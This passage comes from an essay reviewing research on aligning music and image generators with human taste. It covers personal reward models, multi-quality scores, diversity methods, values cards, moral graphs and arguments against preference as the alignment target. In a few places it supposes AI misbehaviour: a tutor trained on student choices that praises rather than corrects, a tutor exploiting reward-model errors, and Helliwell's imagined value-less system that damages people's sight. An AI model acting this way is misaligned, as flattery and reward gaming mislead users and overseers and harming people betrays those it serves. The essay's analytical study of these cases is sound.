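Once PAL has learned its prototypes, a new user only has to make enough choices for the model to estimate her weights. Chen, Rege and colleagues tried 1 to 1,000 choices from simulated users with interests such as art, literature or mathematics. Models with more prototypes needed more choices because they had more weights to estimate. Poddar and colleagues used two to eight answers, but their encoder only had to distinguish a few artificial types of user.

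The number of questions needed depends mostly on how well they separate people. Suppose there are two equally common groups, and one chooses a divisive piece over a bland one 88% of the time while the other does so 12% of the time. Going by the majority of answers to three such questions identifies a new user's group 96% of the time. If the rates are 60% and 40%, the same accuracy takes about 75 questions. Poddar and colleagues therefore let the system pick the questions whose answers it expects to be most informative about $z$. In a simulated task, this gave the same performance with half as many questions.

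Real listeners probably differ in more than two ways, and some of their preferences may follow no pattern. If a woman loves one sonata because her mother used to play it, a model can't infer that from her other choices. Personal models can also narrow what each user gets. A model would place someone who has only chosen pop near other pop fans, and a generator that maximises her score would give her little chance to discover jazz.

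### Scoring several qualities

A reward model can also give separate scores for qualities such as style, emotion and originality. A developer can then serve people with different tastes without training a new model for each person. Suppose a lament scores 5 for emotion and 1 for originality, while an electronic piece scores 1 and 5. Their averages are equal, but a user who asks for something moving should get the lament. If she doesn't say what she wants, the developer can use her past choices to estimate how much weight she gives each quality.

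However, developers often combine the scores back into one. MuseCritic writes a critique of a song and gives five scores, none of them for emotion or originality. Zhuang and colleagues averaged the five with equal weight to predict which of two songs people chose. Even if the critique explains that a chorus arrives too early, readers can't tell from the average why the song lost marks.

A weighted sum also cannot represent some reasonable preferences. A third song might score 2.8 for both emotion and originality. If emotion has weight $w$ and originality $1-w$, the lament gets $1+4w$ and the electronic piece gets $5-4w$. At least one of these scores is always 3 or higher, while the third song always gets 2.8, so no weights put it first. Yet a listener who cannot stand cold or derivative songs would choose it. To represent her, the model could score each song by its weakest quality, or learn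 from her choices how the qualities interact.

Separate scores help only if they measure different things. In Ma and colleagues' data, annotators usually thought that the piece they found more musical also fitted the request better. If annotators rate a song they like higher on every quality, a model trained on their ratings will produce scores for style, emotion and originality that all measure the same thing.

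### Writing down what a listener seems to want

A system could try to describe a listener's taste in words, such as "she likes low, slow melodies", instead of fitting numbers. The listener could then read and correct the description. Hidaka and colleagues had a language model infer such descriptions from rankings alone.

The listeners were the team's 16 simulated raters, which scored music from 0 to 100 by fixed rules. In each of 20 rounds, the model formed three hypotheses about what might please the listener and wrote one short piece to test each. The listener ranked these pieces against the best one so far. Every five rounds, the model wrote a new description of the listener's criteria.

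Over 480 runs, the system closed an average of 52% of the gap to a perfect score. Picking the best of an equal number of varied pieces written without feedback closed 62%. Half of the system's progress came in the first round. Rankings clearly helped with only two of the 16 rules, one for very low notes and one for rising melodies at 150 beats per minute. Both rules describe music that the model seldom wrote unprompted.

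Even the "no feedback" approach needs somebody to find the best of the varied pieces. A simulated rater can do this instantly. A person would have to hear 61 pieces either way, and might find 20 small rankings easier than one large one.

The written descriptions contributed almost nothing while the model could see the recent rankings. When the researchers removed the descriptions from rounds six to ten, average progress changed by 0.13 points out of 100. In one run, the model reached a perfect score for rising melodies without writing that the melody should rise.

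Success also did not carry over to judging new music. The researchers asked the model to predict, for five of the rules, which of two unseen pieces the rater would prefer. Average accuracy for each rule ranged from 46% to 62%, depending on what information the model had. The model was better at writing new pieces. For four of the five rules, pieces it wrote with both the description and the full history scored higher on average than pieces written with no information about the rater. Part of this gain may have come from imitation, since pieces that more closely resembled one in the history tended to score higher.

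Simulated raters make such experiments easy to run and give each prediction a definite right answer, but they differ from human listeners. One of the 16 gives full marks to a piece in which every note is the same G. The rules ignore overall quality, so the system could succeed with bare scales that a person would reject. Simulated ratings are also free of fatigue, changes of mind and misjudgment. These differences could make human criteria harder to infer, but human criteria could also be easier to infer if people mostly want music closer to what the model already generates. Settling this would require a study with human listeners.

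### Making variety part of the goal

Developers can also try to stop preference mode collapse directly. Chen, Hu and colleagues do this with D²-Align, which corrects a reward model before training a generator on it. The reward model HPSv2.1 turns the prompt and the image into lists of numbers and scores how closely they point in the same direction. D²-Align shifts the prompt's list, $e$, by a learned correction $b$:

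$$e_+ = \mathrm{norm}(e+b), \quad e_- = \mathrm{norm}(e-b), \quad \tilde{e} = e_- + 1.5\,(e_+ - e_-)$$

where "norm" rescales a list to length one. Ignoring the rescaling, this moves the prompt by $2b$. In the first stage, the generator stays fixed while 3,000 steps of training find the $b$ that gives its images the highest corrected scores. In the second, $b$ stays fixed while the generator learns to raise the corrected score.

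The first stage uses no new human judgements. Because $b$ learns from images that the generator made before preference training, the correction may work partly by moving the target towards the generator's original look. The penalty in RLHF also keeps a generator near its starting point, though by different means.

After training, style coverage rose from 0.179 to 0.253 and layout variety from 0.563 to 0.636. Average similarity between faces fell from 0.280 to 0.251, while tonal variety hardly changed. Twenty evaluators compared images from five systems for 100 ordinary prompts, and chose D²-Align's as the best overall 48% of the time. Most of the rival methods trained for much longer, but Chen, Hu and colleagues also compared their method with and without the correction, and the corrected version did better on every measure they report for that comparison.

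D²-Align still does not reward variety itself. Most prompts in its variety test specify the style, face or lighting, so good results mainly show that the generator follows different requests. The generator could pass the test and still paint every fire hydrant the same way when the prompt names no style.

Quality-diversity search makes variety a goal. The developer divides possible works into cells, for example by mood and tempo, and the system keeps the best work found so far in each. It makes new works by altering the ones it has kept. A new work can replace only the work in its own cell, so a lament never has to compete with a dance track. With five moods and five tempos, the search can end with 25 different songs.

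People can supply the measure of quality by comparing works within a cell. They can also say which of two works is more like a third, and a model can learn from their answers which differences people notice. This avoids relying on a programmer's idea of variety, which might count two nearly identical songs in different keys as far apart. Hidaka and colleagues' result gives some indirect support for searching widely, since their varied pieces served most of the simulated raters at least as well as the guided ones. But the study did not test quality-diversity search or use human raters.

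A similar idea can be built into RLHF by scoring each work relative to others in its style. If $s(y)$ is the style of output $y$, the adjusted score is

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\big[e^{r(x,y')/\beta} \,\big|\, s(y') = s(y)\big]$$

The optimal generator then improves the works within each style but leaves every style's share unchanged. Two styles that began at 50% each would stay there, even if 69% of annotators preferred one of them and $\beta$ were 0.1. This also preserves imbalances, so a generator that learned from hardly any abstract paintings would go on producing hardly any. Works within a style still compete on score. If grain lowers the score, the highest-scoring grainy photograph may be the one with the least grain.

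### When the user has not said

A personal model has no information about the taste of a new user who has made no choices and asks only for "a song". Chen, Rege and colleagues suggest starting with the average of the known users' ideal points. If half of those users like warm colours and half like cool ones, the new user gets something neutral, which may suit neither group.

A model that predicts the whole range of opinion still needs a rule for choosing between outputs. Suppose everyone rates a bland song 6, while a strange one divides listeners evenly between 10 and 3. The average favours the strange song, a cautious score that subtracts the spread from the average favours the bland one, and a vote ties. A developer who thinks delighting one listener justifies disappointing another could add the spread instead, and the strange song would win easily. These rules all use the same ratings,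 but all except the vote assume that one person's 10 means the same as another's, which choices between pairs cannot show.

The developer could show several songs or ask a question first. That works for someone making a birthday card, but a café can play only one song at a time. Its owner may also be asking for music that mostly other people will hear, so a model of her own taste could serve the wrong person. She could choose to play what most customers like or to avoid anything that some of them hate, but if she doesn't specify, the system will use the developer's default.

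## Targets other than preference

Even a perfect model of every customer's taste would not be enough to determine what music a café should play. That also depends on whose taste counts and what the music is for. Some researchers therefore propose aligning AI systems to something other than preferences. In their proposals, people's choices are at most evidence about the real target, which might be a standard of good teaching, a set of values supported by reasons, or a community's sense of what is fitting.

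### Standards that fit a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue against preference as the target roughly as follows:

1. People work out their preferences from reasons and values.
2. A recorded preference leaves the reasons out. It may mean that someone would choose an option, likes it more, or judges it better overall.
3. Without the reasons, a model is unlikely to extend her preferences to new options in ways she would endorse, and cannot say what to do when they change or conflict.
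4. So developers should align systems to something more basic than preferences.

The third premise is weakest for familiar kinds of song, where reward models often predict choices correctly. It is stronger for qualities that depend on more than the work itself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that judging whether a research paper is novel means comparing it with a whole field. A song's originality also depends on the songs that came before it, which aren't in the recording. The premise is also stronger when people want to change their tastes. Someone may practise an art form to appreciate it better, and a system that serves her present preferences works against that aim.

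Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a single score can still work for a system that only buys groceries or only plans trips, because people usually know how to trade cost against quality in those tasks. Choosing background music for a dinner may be similar.

For systems with a wider job, they propose standards that fit each system's role, to be negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. A general assistant should follow the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant admits that it is unsure what the user values, and does not pretend to know which option is better when two are hard to compare. It lets the user's values develop without manipulating them, and it respects other people's values.

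The proposal is easy to apply to music teachers and museum guides, though the paper discusses neither. Suppose a developer trains an AI music tutor on which of two lessons students prefer. If 70% of students choose a lesson that praises their playing over one that points out a wrong rhythm, training will favour a tutor that praises them. A good teacher corrects the rhythm, picks pieces slightly beyond the students' ability, and helps them hear things they used to miss. She also leaves them free to prefer film music to Bach once they know both.

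A defender of preferences might use the choices the student would make after a year of lessons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider such informed preferences a partial solution. But the lessons shape those preferences. After a year of either jazz or Bach, the student may be glad he learned it, so the tutor can't use his later preferences to decide which to teach.

A gallery guide also should not make things up, even though visitors may enjoy invented gossip about a painter more than the truth. If a visitor asks whether a Vermeer is better than a Rothko, the guide need not rank them, since there may be no correct ranking. It can point out what each painter does with colour and let her look for herself, which also protects the activity that Nguyen thinks people want from art.

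This proposal has to account for disagreement about what a role requires, as does Lopes's theory that aesthetic reasons come from a person's role in a practice. One good piano teacher insists on scales and another starts with improvisation. Both might accept the standard "help the student progress", but it is too vague to decide between their lessons. Some roles also have hardly any standard beyond pleasing the user. If someone asks a generator for a song to enjoy in the bath, it does its job well if she enjoys the song.

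Developers could adopt a new target and keep most of their methods. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that annotators who judge whether an answer is helpful or truthful are already applying a standard, not reporting what they personally like. A developer could ask music teachers which of two lessons is better taught and fit a Bradley-Terry model to their answers. The scores would at least reflect the teachers' judgments of teaching quality rather than their personal tastes, though they would still leave out the teachers' reasons, and an AI tutor trained on them could still exploit the reward model's errors.

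### Values recorded with their reasons

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) try to record the reasons as well. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely means to something else. Someone looking for a restaurant where she can reconnect with an old friend needs one that is open, but she values one that allows intimacy. They also want each value to specify what a person pays attention to when she acts on it. "Honesty" then becomes several values, because one person looks for the limits of her evidence while another looks for words that her listener won't misunderstand.

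A chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 interviews each participant. If she answers with a slogan, the chatbot may ask about a time when she lived by it, or about someone she admires and what that person would pay attention to. It then writes a "values card", which she can edit, with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to.

Participants also judge which cards are wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another in a given context if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other there. The new value may clarify what was important about the old one, or balance it with other things that matter. GPT-4 writes stories about people who move from one value to another, and each participant reads three and says whether the character became wiser. If a majority agrees, the system draws an arrow from the old value to the new one. The team calls the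 cards and arrows together a moral graph.

To find the leading values, the team uses PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages. It models a reader who follows arrows from value to value, but jumps to a random value 15% of the time and whenever she reaches a dead end. The more time she spends at a value, the higher it ranks. If three values each have an arrow to A, and A has a single arrow to D, she spends 34% of her time at A and 38% at D, so D ranks higher even though only one arrow points to it.

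A value that few people think of can therefore reach the top. The team tried the process on 500 Americans, who each chose one of three questions to discuss. On the abortion question, women with experience of the decision most often described the value "Informed Autonomy". As more judgements came in, this value rose to the top by PageRank but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. This is only one value on one question, but a similar process for art might find the values of Hume's good judges without anyone picking the judges first.

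The trial produced 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle, and 89% of participants thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. The agreement about which values are wiser is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change seem like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's biases could influence the results. A stricter test would show some participants an equally persuasive story in which the character makes the opposite change.

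Participants accepted cards written for other questions about as often as cards written for their own (38.3% against 38.2%). The team takes this as evidence that the values apply to new situations. But people may approve of any attractive card, in which case their votes would be weak evidence of which value suits which situation.

### A card for silence

A card could describe an aesthetic value such as attention to silence in music. It might list rests that change how the next note sounds, how long a pianist lets the last chord ring, and pauses that a nervous player hurries through. A listener can care about these things for their own sake, so they fit the definition.

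The card would also record a person's reason for a choice, which the choice alone doesn't show. Two people may pick the same sparse piano recording, one for its silences and the other because it helps him fall asleep. Only the first reason belongs on a card, since the second treats the music as a means to an end. The card would therefore be better evidence of aesthetic value than the choice, but it wouldn't help a user who wants music to sleep to.

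It is harder to say when one aesthetic value is wiser than another. A music student who wants only to play quietly may learn that she liked the contrast between sound and silence. This is a gain in wisdom by Klingefjord and colleagues' definition, because the second value explains the appeal of the first. But a listener who loves silence may also come to love dense orchestral sound without learning why silence appealed to her, and she may go on wanting both. Klingefjord and colleagues would call this a shift in focus, which they try to exclude. A graph of aesthetic values might therefore have many cards and few arrows between them, and would seldom determine which value a generator should follow.

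The card also doesn't specify which silences are good. A critic can use it to decide where to listen, but she still has to hear whether a particular rest works. A generator rewarded for following the card might just insert pauses. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest that annotators or a language model could rate how well each output follows the leading value, or that developers could use the graph to pair better outputs with worse ones. Either way, training would again depend on scores or comparisons.

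Written values can also change the people who use them. *The message hidden within the pattern* argues that people already simplify their values in ways that make them easier for machines to satisfy, and attributes this to what Nguyen calls value capture. For example, a music student whose practice app gives her marks for silence may start counting rests instead of listening to them.

### Values, tastes and fads

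*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes aligning companies, markets and governments, as well as AI systems, with what people value. It describes how a social media user's desire for meaningful connection becomes an engagement figure for the recommender system, a count of daily users for the company and quarterly revenue for the market. Similarly, a music service that records only how many minutes a listener plays could miss her wish for songs that reward attention.

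Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", such as values cards, which give values a definite structure and keep the reasons for them. Such models should separate values from other signals, represent what people value collectively, and help apply values to new situations. Economists have instead tried to correct preferences, for instance by excluding choices made under addiction. Edelman and colleagues argue that deciding what to exclude requires a judgement about what is good for people. Collecting preferences also requires a theory of value, they argue, because the possible comparisons are endless and someone must choose which ones to ask about.

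Edelman and colleagues' first requirement, to separate values from tastes, passing fads and addictions, is awkward for art. Much of what a music generator has to model is taste, such as a fondness for low cellos. One could adapt Kant's distinction and set aside only what a listener finds agreeable, while keeping what she judges beautiful, but somebody would then have to draw that line for every listener. Edelman and colleagues want to pick out values that most people would recognise as legitimate. That would work for love or responsibility, but most people may not see what a devotee of noise music finds in it.

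### Doing what suits the occasion

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, doubt that people share some hidden objective for AI to discover. In their view, societies hold together because they have ways of settling conflicts, even though their members want different things. One of these ways is a shared sense of what is appropriate, which people maintain by approving and disapproving of one another's behaviour. What counts as appropriate depends on context, is often arbitrary and changes over time. For example, audiences clap after a solo in a jazz club, but at many symphony concerts anyone who claps between movements gets disapproving looks.

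Leibo and colleagues model human decisions as a kind of pattern completion, much like a language model continuing a text. For example, an organist at a funeral recognises the occasion and plays what organists usually play at funerals. On this account, the brain samples a likely continuation of what came before, and it does not need a single score to maximise.

Language models have learned similar patterns from human writing, so Leibo and colleagues think one can simply tell a model to behave like a human janitor. A museum could likewise tell a model to behave like a gallery guide. The model might then follow standards that nobody could write down. For instance, people know roughly how close to stand to someone they are talking to, but can't state the rule precisely.

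However, music can be appropriate and still dull, as lift music usually is. MusicLM's original training had the same limitation, which is why its developers turned to preference data. Leibo and colleagues accept that a shared sense of what is appropriate can also stabilise bad behaviour. Their theory allows conventions to change, but explaining how they change does not show which changes make music better.

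### The case for some misalignment

Helliwell (2024), in *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem*, argues that the problem of aligning AI with human values, as researchers usually frame it, covers aesthetic values as well as moral ones. But she thinks full alignment would be undesirable in art.

In *#14 Alice Helliwell*, an episode of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, Helliwell explains how an AI system's values might differ from ours. Some systems rely more on texture than on shape when they sort images, while people rely more on shape. A system that detected people's liking for landscapes might infer that they like green things rather than trees. It might also have a different threshold for boredom and keep offering almost the same picture.

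Some departures from what people prefer could be valuable. Van Gogh's first audiences did not appreciate his work, and Helliwell thinks that a system that always gave people what they believed they wanted would leave no room for work like his. She also finds AI images with extra fingers and misplaced features interesting for their weirdness, because no human artist would fail in that way. Training a generator with a reward model that penalised malformed hands would remove this quality.

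She still wants AI to have some human values, though. She imagines a system without any that learns people enjoy dining in the dark, and permanently damages their sight to give them a similar experience. Her conclusion supports what the philosopher Martin Peterson calls moderate value alignment. As she explains it, AI should align with some human values but not with all of them all the time, and this alignment shouldn't be limited to cases where its values and ours would clash. One reason is that people are often poor judges of what is good for them or for humanity.

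One of the podcast's hosts suggests that innovative art may serve values people already have, and broaden their idea of what is beautiful. If so, a system fully aligned with people's values, rather than their current preferences, could still have painted like Van Gogh. Helliwell replies that a system could not discover values that people are not yet aware of and do not show in their behaviour. The reply is a good one for systems trained only on choices, but it does not rule out full alignment for a system that learns values another way.

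Her argument also needs a way to tell valuable misalignment from ordinary misalignment. People remember Van Gogh but not the painters whom the public ignored with good reason. If one unpopular style in a thousand later wins lasting admiration, a generator that departs from popular taste at random will nearly always produce one of the other 999, and somebody will still have to recognise the exception. The argument is therefore a stronger case for building generators that can make unpopular work than for any particular replacement for preference data. Guo and colleagues, who cite Helliwell in arguing against a universal aesthetic standard, found that some reward models give lower scores to blur and sadness even when the user asks for them. This suggests that too much agreement with average taste is the more pressing risk.

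### In defence of preferences

Preferences are observable, so a developer can test a model's predictions against people's choices. It is much harder to check whether a system has learned what a wise listener values or how a good guide behaves. The obvious check is to ask people, but their answers may be no more reliable than their choices between songs.

Relying on preferences also limits paternalism. A listener who asks for a sentimental ballad may not want the system to steer her towards Schubert based on what it infers about her deeper values. Expert standards can also become dated, as Hume's confident ranking of Addison above Bunyan shows. Training on users' choices at least gives a developer evidence of how many people like the ballad.

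There is also a mathematical argument for pooling preferences, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe before criticising it. Suppose that the preferences of $n$ people, and those of the system, all satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Suppose also that the people agree about how likely each outcome is, and that whenever all of them prefer one option to another, the system does too. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that the system's utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

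$$U = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,U_i$$

where $U_i$ is the utility function of person $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight.

A system that ranked options in any other way would break one of these conditions, perhaps by going against a unanimous preference. The theorem does not fix the weights, but Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because a fair judge should imagine being equally likely to be any of the people. The theorem also requires complete preferences and choices between gambles, so it does not apply directly to pairwise votes on songs.

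Finally, someone must choose the standard that replaces preference. Klingefjord and colleagues wrote the definition of "wiser", and a majority of their participants decided which values met it. A negotiated standard for music tutors would depend on who negotiated it. Preference data also depends on people's choices, since a developer picks the annotators, the pairs they compare and the question they answer. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* argues that RLHF, crowdsourcing and lists of written principles all fail to accommodate reasonable moral disagreement, so people who disagree with the results lack good reason to accept them.

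Disagreement matters less for most art, because two listeners can have different songs. But when people have to share the result, as in a café or a school music course, somebody decides for others. It then helps if those affected can read the standard and object to it. That would be hard with 300,000 votes, but they could do it with a values card or a page of teaching standards.

### What has been tried on art

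The moral graph has been tested, but only on three questions, about abortion, a boy who won't do his homework, and the weapons used in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. Klingefjord and colleagues left the training of a model on the graph for later work. Edelman and colleagues call thick models of value mostly theoretical, with few implementations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer a research agenda, Leibo and colleagues a theory, and Helliwell a philosophical argument. None of this is direct evidence that a target other than preference would lead to better music or pictures.

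MuseCritic, which scores songs on five stated qualities, is closer to a working aesthetic standard. But its developers measured its success by how closely it matched experts' marks and listeners' votes, so they were still testing how well it predicted people's judgements.

Testing a target other than preference would require measuring success by something other than preference. A developer could build two music tutors, one trained on which lessons students prefer and the other on which lessons experienced teachers consider better, and assign students to them at random. After six months, musicians could judge recordings of the students' playing without knowing which tutor each student had used. The students could also describe what they now hear in a piece that they had missed at the start. The tutor trained on students' preferences might still do better, if students who enjoy their lessons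 practise more.
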